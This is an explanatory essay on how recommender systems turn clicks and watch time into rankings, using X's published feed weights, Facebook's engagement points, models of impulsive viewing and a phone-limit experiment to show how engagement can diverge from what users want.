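# How automated systems distort outcomes when they infer what users want

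## What it means for a system to infer what people want

Many online services choose what to show people without asking them what they want. A video app chooses the next clip, a shop fills its front page and a news site orders its headlines, all using records of what people did before. Software that selects and orders items for a particular person is called a recommender system. Similar inferences help companies place advertisements, set prices and tune the answers of AI assistants. In each case the software treats behaviour as evidence of what a person wants and acts on it, and may give her something she did not want.

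### The four steps

A system starts by recording signals, which are pieces of behaviour, such as clicks, pauses or purchases, that it treats as evidence of what someone wants. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, sort signals into five groups: people examine items (they linger on a page, replay a song, buy a lamp), save them, refer to them, annotate them, or create something of their own. Such signals are also called implicit feedback, as opposed to explicit feedback such as a star rating, where the person means to give an opinion. The distinction isn't sharp, because someone may deliberately bookmark a recipe to keep it for dinner without meaning to instruct the software.

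The system infers a preference from the signals, often by comparing the person with other people, a technique called collaborative filtering. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) explains that this technique assumes people with similar behaviour or backgrounds have similar preferences. The model usually computes the chance that a person will watch, like or reply, and the designers interpret a high chance as meaning that the person wants the item.

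The system then uses its inferences to choose what to show. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence, in which software gathers a few hundred or a few thousand candidate items, gives each a ranking score, usually a weighted sum of predicted actions, and shows the person the top of the list. The system records the person's response as evidence for the next round. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the same loop as running from behaviour to data, to algorithm, to exposure and back to behaviour.

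A hypothetical user, Ruth, opens a video app at eleven at night for a quick look. The first clip shows a man restoring a rusty axe, and she watches to the end. The app logs a completed view, raises its estimate of her interest in restoration videos and plays another. Forty minutes later, she puts the phone down and tells her sister she wishes she had stopped after ten minutes. The app has logged forty minutes of finished clips but not her wish, so it opens with another restoration video the next evening.

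Her complaint is realistic. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, for a week. After social media sessions, participants rated their regret from 1 to 7 and reported whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. Across 1,445 sessions, regret was much more closely associated with exceeding the intended time than with session length. In separate statistical models, the coefficients were 0.76 for exceeding the intended time and 0.36 for duration. When both were in one model, they were 0.72 and 0.18. The sample is small, and participants answered both questions in the same survey, so a bad mood could have raised both ratings. Ruth's session is also long for this group, whose median session was 1.4 minutes. Still, the finding matters for the recording step, because the system logs the same watch time for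 a forty-minute session whether or not the user meant to watch that long.

### Preference, utility and engagement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". "Ruth likes restoration videos" is therefore incomplete without what she likes them better than, such as cookery clips or sleep.

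Utility is a number representing how good an outcome is for a person. In much of economics, the numbers only rank outcomes. If U is the utility function, then U(X) ≥ U(Y) exactly when the person ranks X at least as high as Y, so an outcome scored 10 is better than one scored 5, but not necessarily twice as good. Which outcome has the higher utility also depends on the standard used to judge what is better for the person. Ten minutes had higher utility than forty according to what Ruth said to her sister, but lower utility according to what she did.

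"Preference" can mean several things. A stated preference is what a person says she wants when asked. A revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, assuming that people choose what they prefer. A reflective preference is what she would want after calm and informed thought. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires full pertinent information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning, and *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) adds a richer set of options and enough self-control. Nobody can observe a reflective preference, so anyone who appeals to one is estimating it, and a company, a regulator and a parent may reach different estimates.

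Engagement is measured activity on a service, such as clicks, replies, watch time and session length. Stray and colleagues define it more narrowly, as behaviour in the ordinary course of use that is thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) says engagement signals are often "only a crude proxy for user utility", because data on utility itself are rarely available. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, list some of the ways engagement can differ from value. People reply to a post because it made them angry, click on an item to find out what it is, or watch out of temptation. Even measuring attention is partly guesswork. The news logs used in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026)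 record that a reader opened an article but not whether she read it.

### Where the revealed-preference assumption came from

Economists developed the idea of revealed preference while trying to remove feelings from their subject. According to Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, the theories of consumer choice that began in the 1870s explained purchases by the pleasure they gave, which no one could observe. In the 1930s and 1940s economists kept the word utility but reduced it to a ranking. Paul Samuelson wanted to go further, and in 1938 he proposed to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and building the theory on choices alone. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, her choice reveals A as preferred to B.

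Inferring what a shopper wants from what she buys requires her choices to be consistent. The condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if she picks A when she could afford B, she does not pick B on another day when she could afford A. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys one apple and two pears for $5, when two apples and one pear would have cost $4. The next day the prices swap, and she buys two apples and one pear for $5, when the first basket would have cost $4. Each day she passes over a cheaper basket that she buys on the other day, so no fixed ranking in which more fruit is better can explain both purchases.

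Economists came to use the theory to derive a person's ranking from her observed choices and to test whether people choose consistently. Lecture notes by the economist Isaac trace how these tools developed. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of choices, so that someone who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C never reveals one for C over A. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed that any finite list of prices and purchases free of such contradictions fits some utility function, and gave a way to construct one. His result guarantees a function that reproduces the choices, but it doesn't establish whether those choices did the shopper any good.

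Many economists took that further step anyway. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a firm consensus, before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, that the preferences people reveal in choice measure their welfare. Experiments then showed that people's choices shift with features of the situation that have no plausible bearing on their welfare. Even reasonable choices can be hard to interpret. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange, though her taste for apples is the same in both cases. By Isaac's account, Samuelson himself had softened by 1947, accepting that theories of choice and theories of preference could complement each other, and most economists never followed him in removing mental states from economics.

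### Why the assumption suits software

Engineers have a practical reason to infer what people want from their behaviour, because behavioural data is plentiful and asking people directly is harder. Stray and colleagues say there is many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than survey answers or paid annotation, since a service can show a survey to only a small fraction of its users and only so often. Ratings also take effort, and Jannach and colleagues point out that most items in a catalogue like Amazon's have none.

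Companies also moved away from ratings because, according to *Recognising the importance of preference change*, systems that used ratings predicted behaviour less well. That test favours behavioural data, because past watching has an obvious advantage in predicting future watching. If the goal had been to predict Ruth's verdict at twenty to twelve, asking her a question might have worked better than using the log.

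Stated answers have faults too, so the case for relying on behaviour is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Jannach and colleagues observe that many people rate a film for its quality when a recommender needs to know whether they enjoyed it, and survey respondents tend to give answers that others would approve of. If a man gives every documentary five stars but watches comedies each night, what he watches is at least as good a guide to what he wants as his ratings are.

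Software lacks the economist's knowledge of the alternatives. In the theory, a shopper faces known prices and a known budget, so a researcher can list what she turned down. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that the options open to a user restrict her behaviour and can confound any reading of it. The app has a record of the clips it offered Ruth, but not of the book by her bed or the fact that she has to be up at six. Her watching a nineteenth clip is evidence that she preferred it to the others on offer, and perhaps to putting the phone down at that moment, but it reveals very little about how she would like to spend her evenings.

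### What "distorted" can mean

A distortion is a difference between what a system delivers and a named standard. Any selection differs from some other selection, so calling a feed distorted is meaningless unless the critic names the standard. Arguments about these systems mostly rely on three standards: what the person says they want, what they would want on reflection, and the effects on other people.

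Judged by what Ruth said she wanted, her session ran thirty minutes too long. But suppose she has had a miserable week and decides on Sunday, after thinking it over, that the axe clips were the best rest she got. The session then meets the standard of reflection, even though it fails the standard of what she said. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the app shows her ten minutes of clips praising a herbal cure, and she closes it pleased. She has no complaint, but she would not have wanted to see any of the clips if she had known that the cure does nothing.

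Now suppose the ten minutes are clips mocking a teacher at a nearby school. Ruth enjoys them, says so, and on Sunday still thinks they were funny, but the clips have made the teacher famous, and the teacher gets threats. The outcome meets both standards that refer to Ruth. Stray and colleagues count content makers and people who do not use the service among those a recommender affects, and *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* adds that a recommender can rarely observe such social values as a separate choice. The standards overlap, since people have preferences about other people. If Ruth would be sorry for the teacher once she knew, the clips also fail on reflection. But the threats count against the outcome whether or not she is sorry, so effects on others need their own standard.

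Much of the evidence compares only two of the possible measures of what people want, their stated preferences and their behaviour. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults on social media, again found that the two differ. Its participants saw a feed curated by users as encouraging more thoughtful engagement than one built to maximise engagement. Deciding which of the two measures matches what people would endorse on reflection requires further argument, because people can hold conflicting wishes, such as wanting both to watch the next clip and to go to bed early.

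### Mistakes and motives

Some distortions are simple errors of inference. Ruth buys a fishing rod for her brother, and the shop shows her fishing tackle for a month. She leaves a video playing while she answers the door, and the app counts those minutes as interest. Nobody benefits from these errors, and a company that noticed them would want to fix them.

A company can also understand a person well and act against her wishes because doing so makes money. Suppose the makers of Ruth's app know from their own surveys that people like her want to stop at ten minutes, but they keep autoplay on because longer sessions sell more advertising. Better data would correct the mistake about fishing tackle but wouldn't change the autoplay. Lerman describes something between the two, a mismatch that is "functional, not intended": the software does what its designers built it to do, but the signals it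 optimises favour quick reactions over considered judgement. Her argument draws on other people's findings, and it fits cases in which no one has misread a click or planned a harm. It is harder to call the mismatch unintended once a company has measured it and left it alone.

Users may find it difficult to tell a system that misjudges what they want from one that puts its operator's interests first, because both can produce the same feed. Dissatisfied participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* felt that the algorithms followed an agenda irrelevant to their preferences, but poor guesses about those preferences could have given the same impression.

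Real products often mix the two. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company began asking viewers of its short videos to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. The answers showed that its earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that more than half of the videos they identified as true interests were not. A model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2%, and the share of true interests it caught rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Asking viewers had improved the inference. Meta also wanted people to come back to the app more often, and it reports that in tests with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. The change served both viewers and the company, at least as far as the survey could measure. But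 the survey asked about the match between a video and a person's interests, so Ruth could have answered 5 for every axe video and still wished she had stopped at ten minutes.

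## How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

Ruth's video app is imaginary, but X, formerly Twitter, has published the code for a feed that works in much the same way. The code is in a repository named x-algorithm on the code-sharing site GitHub. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X's engineers announced the release on 20 January 2026, ten days after the company's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish the code within a week and update it every four weeks after that. A fuller version followed on 15 May.

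Both versions left out the weights that determine the order of the feed. The code multiplies predictions about the reader by these weights, but in January they were still hidden in configuration files, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. X did not publish them until 13 August. In a statement quoted in Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026), the company said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair".

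Outsiders can now read the weights but can't check the predictions. The August code includes the software that trains and runs X's model, but X supplies scaled-down settings and synthetic data for experiments outside the company (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site). Outsiders can therefore follow the arithmetic, but they can't work out a particular post's score for a particular reader.

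### From thousands of posts to thirty-five

Suppose Ruth also opens her feed on X. In the repository's documentation, X (2026) describes two main sources of posts. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts she follows. Another, called Phoenix, looks for posts from accounts she doesn't follow. It turns her history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, turns every post into a list of the same length, and returns the posts whose lists best match hers. To measure a match, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. If Ruth's list were (2, 1), a post with the list (3, 0) would score 6 and one with (0, 3) would score 3, so the first would be the better match. Real lists are much longer, and even the miniature model that X supplied in May uses 256 numbers.

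Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, posts from people she has blocked, and posts containing words she has muted. Her blocks and muted words are explicit instructions, so the software can apply them without inferring what she wants.

The remaining posts go to a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which X adapted from an earlier release of the Grok model. The transformer takes in a candidate post and the sequence of Ruth's past actions on X, such as liking, answering or sharing posts. It then estimates the probability of each action she might take in response to the candidate post. The May documentation lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, following or blocking the author, and reporting the post. By August the number of predictions had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted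 reading of the code.

The transformer scores each post without reference to the other candidates. X does this to keep the scores consistent and to let the app store and reuse them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that a reader who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed built from the same stored scores. However, the scores don't account for the posts that will appear around each one in the feed. Ruth might enjoy a joke after a recipe but find it tasteless after news of an earthquake.

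A few thousand candidate posts enter this process, 50 remain after scoring, and 35 appear on the screen. The system keeps the extra 15 because later checks for spam and violent material will remove some posts.

### The weighted sum

To put the posts in order, the software has to turn many probabilities into one number. X uses a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), taken over all the actions

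Suppose a feed scores two posts on only two actions, liking and replying. The model predicts a 0.10 chance that Ruth will like post A and a 0.01 chance that she will reply to it. For post B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so A goes first. If the weight on replies is raised to 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B goes first.

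Ruth's preferences and history are the same in both rankings, and so are the model's predictions about her. The order flips once a reply counts for more than three times as much as a like, and an engineer cannot determine from her behaviour whether the weight should be above or below that ratio. A high weight serves people if they mostly reply to posts they are glad to have read, but works against them if they mostly reply to posts that annoyed them. Choosing a weight therefore requires a judgement about what an action means, or about how much the company wants it to happen.

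The network estimates what Ruth will do, and people at X decide how much each possible action should count. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale examined the May code and found that it still used a weighted sum of 22 actions, tuned by engineers. X's documentation says that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and relies mainly on the transformer. That may be a fair account of how X predicts behaviour, but it plays down the engineers' role in weighting those predictions.

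### What X's weights reward

These are some of the weights in the August release, as Antipov lists them.

| Action the model predicts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
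| Reporting the post | −234 |

Under X's weights, a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the second ranking above. A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.17, so B still ranks higher. The negative weights can reverse that order. If the model also predicts a 3 in 1,000 chance that Ruth will block B's author, B loses 0.003 × 31.2, or about 0.09, and drops to 0.08, below A.

The weights in X's table multiply the probability that this particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. When X published the table, some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. Reports are also rare, with an average probability more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a typical post has a 0.05 chance of a like, its chance of a report is below 0.00005. The chance of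 a like then adds 0.025 to the score, and the chance of a report subtracts less than 0.012.

This makes the weights harder to read as judgements, because each published number combines a correction for how rare an action is with a judgement of how much it ought to matter. Muting has a larger penalty than blocking, for example, but that may be only because fewer people mute.

X then adjusts the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep 75%. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that replies and reposts from accounts the reader does follow also keep 75%. X also spreads out similar posts. These corrections account for preferences that separate predictions can't capture. Ruth, for example, might like each of eight posts by one comedian but not want to see all eight in a row.

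A post also scores 0.004 for each second the model predicts a user will spend on it, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like the model is certain of. That balance may change, since Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on users' feeds uncertain.

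### What does a reply mean?

Twitter already weighted replies heavily in 2023, when it first published part of its ranking software. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the author then responded to 75, which, as the marketing company PostEverywhere notes, is 150 times the weight of a like. "Not interested" and similar feedback had a weight of −74, and a report −369. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release highly redacted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* observed that Twitter had already changed the file of weights once since publishing it, and that platforms adjust such numbers often. It also welcomed the large negative weights, because they let people improve a feed by marking what they don't want.

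The figures for 2023 and 2026 are not strictly comparable because the models that produce the probabilities have changed. But both formulas count a reply as much stronger evidence than a like. Neither accounts for a reply's content, so "Thank you, this helped" counts the same as "you should be ashamed of yourself".

In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that the company had known angry replies led to more of it. He was responding to a study of X users, which found that people tended to reply to posts at odds with their own values, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees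 With You* (2026) that platforms interpret both angry and approving engagement as a wish for more.

X tried to fix this by making the weight of a reply depend on who wrote the post. On 13 July Bier had announced a boost for posts between people who follow each other. He said the reason was that the reply section had come to feel like a battleground among strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). He later described the change as a "15x boost" and said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, so the new weight of 20 is four times the usual one rather than 15 times. The effect on a ranking can still be large. If post A comes from a friend and post B does not, A's score rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and A overtakes B again.

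The claim about ragebait is Bier's own, and X controls the data that could confirm it. The reasoning behind the change is sound enough. People probably quarrel less with friends than with strangers, so a reply to a friend is better evidence that the post was welcome. But the formula still counts hostile replies as well as friendly ones, so it will boost posts from friends who like to start arguments.

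### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Facebook met the same problem years earlier, and internal documents show what its staff thought was happening. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the site's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations among friends and family, over articles and videos that people consume passively. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Facebook wanted to move away from a crude measure of engagement, and comments seemed a better sign of value than time spent on the site.

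In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on documents it had obtained about a change to Facebook's feed ranking. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Posts that started arguments did well under this scheme. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of an article listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew thousands of comments, many attacking the article or other commenters. Facebook's researchers wrote that the approach was having unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts.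 Political parties in Europe told the company they had changed what they posted. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

The parties had an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own conduct, and reshared posts might have been worse than others before 2018 too. The documents are better evidence about the emoji reactions. According to an October 2021 Washington Post report on them, Facebook began counting every reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017, and cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. In September 2020 the company reduced the value of the angry face to zero and that of "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Its data scientists found that people then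 saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity on the site did not fall.

That last finding makes the old weight look more like a misreading than a profitable choice. If anger had been holding people's attention, removing it from the formula should have reduced activity on Facebook. The company's record on reshares is harder to explain as a mistake. In 2020 Facebook dropped a boost for posts it expected to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for political and health topics. According to an internal memo quoted by the Journal, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced the count of meaningful interactions.

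Facebook replied that it made the 2018 change to encourage conversations between friends and family, which research had linked to well-being, and that political division had been growing for decades before social media existed. Its executives also argued that any ranking method risks promoting some objectionable content, and that the company has separate teams to deal with it. The documents show that a company trying to reward friendly conversation can also reward quarrels if it counts comments. They do not support the broader charge, which Facebook was also answering, that social media caused political division.

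### Two faults in the record

Even well-chosen weights multiply predictions that the model has learned to make from records of past behaviour. People can respond only to what a feed has shown them. X picks 35 posts from a few thousand candidates, and the average user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today. The log would contain no pottery posts that Ruth liked whether she had never seen one or had seen twenty and disliked them all.

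Engineers call this exposure bias, and neither of the simple ways to handle it works well. They can treat every post without a like as one she didn't want, but then posts about pottery rank lower because she hasn't seen them. Or they can train the model only on posts that appeared on her screen, but an earlier version of the model selected those posts, so the training data has the least information on subjects that version left out. The new model may then leave them out again, so the gap in the record can persist.

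The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing people some items that the ranking alone would not have chosen. X does a little of this. Its software can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. That helps an unknown potter whose post is already among Ruth's candidates, but it does much less for Ruth if the earlier search for posts that match her history never finds any pottery. Exploration also has a drawback for users, who would rather skip most of the extra posts.

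The second fault, position bias, is that people click more on whatever is near the top. In an experiment published in 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University tracked students' eyes during Google searches and, for some students, reversed the order of the results without telling them. These students still favoured links near the top, and the links they chose were on average less relevant than those chosen by students who saw Google's own order.

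A common correction starts by splitting a click into two parts:

P(click) = P(the person looks at that position) × P(click, if she looks)

Suppose 90% of visitors look at the first recipe in a list and 30% look at the tenth, while 9% of all visitors click the first and 6% click the tenth. Dividing each click rate by the share of visitors who looked gives 10% for the first recipe and 20% for the tenth. The tenth recipe therefore appeals to twice the share of people who see it, even though it gets fewer clicks overall.

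To make the correction, engineers need to know how many people look at each position. The most reliable way to find out is to shuffle some results at random and measure how clicks change, but this gives some users a worse list. Measurement is easier in a scrolling feed because the app can record which posts appeared on the screen, though people may scroll past a post without reading it. Dividing clicks by the number of people who looked also assumes that position affects only whether people look. The Cornell team found that the students in its study also trusted the order, and would click a high-placed link even after looking at a better one below it. The correction doesn't remove the effect of that trust, so the resulting clicks still count as evidence of what users wanted.

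## When people act against their own wishes

Correcting for exposure and position gives engineers a more accurate record of what people choose. The record can still mislead them about what people want, because people sometimes choose things they had decided against. Ruth meant to watch clips for ten minutes but watched for forty, and the order of the clips doesn't explain the extra thirty minutes.

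*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this problem. It begins with a party guest who quickly eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl in front of her. Her host sees the empty bowl, concludes that she loves chips and refills it. She eats those too, while hoping that he will put the bowl somewhere else. The host makes things worse for her even though he means well and has watched her closely.

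Like the host, the company in the model wants only to make its users happy, and it has no advertising to sell. It can't observe happiness, so it measures how long people stay and chooses whatever content makes them stay longer. The paper leaves out profit on purpose, to show how much harm a mistaken theory of users can do by itself. It argues that anyone who blames profit for most of the trouble still needs a model of this kind, because the harm a profit-seeking company does also depends on how its users make decisions.

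### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two selves, called system 1 and system 2, share control of her decisions. System 1 is impulsive. If the current item appeals to it, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. It decides whether she opens the app, but after that it has control only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

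Let p be the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The paper calls this the content's "moreishness", as with food that makes people want another bite. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it stays interested. After each item, its interest survives with probability q and otherwise ends for good. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could have been doing instead, such as sleeping. With W set to 1, v = 1.5 means an item is worth 50% more than the alternative.

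A session then has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the session runs for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one is worth v − 1 after subtracting what she gave up. Once its interest ends she would like to leave, but she stays for as long as the items keep tempting the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These extra items give the reflective self nothing and cost 1 each. Adding the two parts gives:

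expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) adds to the length and subtracts the same amount from the utility. Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, so Ruth wants five clips on average and gets 0.5 units of utility from each, or 2.5 in all. The table shows what happens as the clips become more moreish.

| p | Clips she wants | Extra clips | Session length | Net utility |
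|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | +1.5 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | −1.5 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, her sessions grow by half, and a company that takes length as a sign of happiness would see this as a success. Sometimes longer sessions are a success. If p stays at 0.5 and better clips raise q to 0.875, she wants eight clips and watches one extra. That session is also nine clips long, but its utility is +3. Session length alone can't separate the two cases, and it is harder to say whether richer data could.

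### Going cold turkey

The reflective self in the model can estimate how a visit will turn out, including the clips it won't be able to refuse, and it opens the app only if the total is positive. With the numbers above, the total reaches zero when p is about 0.71. Ruth still watches about 7.5 clips a session when p is just below that point, but she stops visiting once p is just above it.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only the moreishness of its content, meaning how strongly it tempts a user to keep going, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. She keeps coming back as long as her utility is above zero, and slightly more moreish content makes her stay longer, so engagement rises until the visits are no longer worth making. If the company makes the content any more moreish, she quits "cold turkey", even though every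 earlier change raised engagement.

The last row of the table therefore describes someone who visits even though a user with perfect foresight would have stayed away. She might follow a link from a friend and land in the feed without having decided to visit, or she might misjudge herself. If Ruth believes that p is 0.7 when it is really 0.8, she expects a utility of about +0.17, opens the app and ends up with −1.5.

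The single sudden exit also depends on the simplifying assumption that her interest ends all at once. An appendix models the value of each item as shrinking steadily instead. The reflective self then picks a point after which it will leave at the first opportunity, and it moves that point earlier as the content gets more moreish. Engagement repeatedly climbs and then drops a little. An analyst would have even more trouble working out what had gone wrong from that jagged line.

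### Chips and salad

The paper doesn't treat all online content as chips. Some is more like salad, which a host can keep refilling without doing harm. A company can't set p, q and v directly. It chooses things it can see, such as a video's topic or length, and each choice brings some combination of the three hidden numbers. The paper calls the set of combinations the company can achieve its "content manifold". If half a feed is science videos with p = 0.2 and half is celebrity gossip with p = 0.8, the whole feed has p = 0.5, and q and v average out in the same way.

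The shape of this set determines whether a company's pursuit of engagement helps or harms the user. If sessions lengthen because the content is more valuable and more lasting, as with salad, both the company and the user gain. If they lengthen only because the content is more moreish, any increase leaves the user worse off. Many cases probably fall in between, since a funnier clip is both harder to resist and better to watch. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p, and q stays at 0.8. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, Ruth's sessions lengthen from five clips to six and her utility climbs from 2.5 to its peak of 3.5. Her utility then falls to zero near p = 0.86, where her sessions have about eleven clips. A company that maximises session length will therefore keep raising p after Ruth's utility has started to fall.

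"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" proves that when the most engaging content isn't the best content, the most engaging content is more moreish, or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second fault can occur without an impulsive self. For example, a long series of instructional videos has this fault if one short video would have taught the same thing.

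Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. Suppose no item has more than a 5% chance of tempting the impulsive self, every item's value lies within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best possible feed would hold Ruth for five items. By their formula, maximising engagement then leaves her at most 0.28 worse off, out of a possible 2.5 or so. A site full of calculus lessons might come close to this. On a poster about the model, they suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views may be the best one. A general video app, where lectures compete with videos of axe restoration, is much less likely to meet either condition.

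App features also change p. Autoplay raises it by giving the reflective self fewer chances to step in, and a reminder to take a break lowers it. The reminder will therefore hardly change the length of a session that the user still wants, but it may end one that she is continuing only on impulse.

A user might also try to teach the algorithm by refusing what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines this strategy with the example of someone who opens a music app at work, hoping for calm songs. She decides deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how many songs she then plays. Suppose she plays ten songs when the music is lively and five when it is calm. An algorithm that maximises listening will keep offering lively music unless she refuses it more than half the time, because ten songs half the time adds up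 to as much listening as five songs every time. Teaching the algorithm this way therefore requires self-control, which she was already short of.

None of these numbers come from a real feed. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a well-meaning company could go wrong in this way, but they leave open how often people watch more than they want. To find out, researchers have to observe the same people both when they plan and when they act.

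### An experiment with phone limits

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song conducted the study in *Digital Addiction* (2021) during the spring and summer of 2020. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not hint at the study's subject. Participants installed an Android app that recorded, every five seconds, which app was on the screen. The results cover 1,933 people's use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps combined.

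The researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the tool closed the app, and most people either had to wait before they could extend the limit or could not extend it at all. Participants did not have to use the tool and were not paid to, but 89% set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the final survey. Access to the tool reduced use of the six services by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to forgo $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

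These choices are a problem for the revealed-preference assumption because setting a limit is also behaviour. An economist who distrusts surveys can dismiss what Ruth told her sister, but it is harder to dismiss people's willingness to pay to have options taken away. On Monday a participant chooses thirty minutes of Instagram for Tuesday, but on Tuesday she wants to go on for an hour, so if choices reveal preferences, hers reveal two that conflict.

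For three weeks, a separate random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the services 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes a day less. Using less for a while seems to have weakened the habit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model but name them as something to add.

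Participants with neither the tool nor the bonus also underestimated their use over the following three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use and offered a reward for accurate predictions. A user who predicts her own use this well is close to the one in the model, but she might keep visiting a feed for some time after it stopped being worthwhile.

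From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on the six services, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because in their calculation each day's excess use strengthens the habit behind the next day's. The 48-minute estimate also depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how people respond to costs, so the 22-minute figure is firmer. In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that the excess varied widely, from below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to above 100 minutes for 13%.

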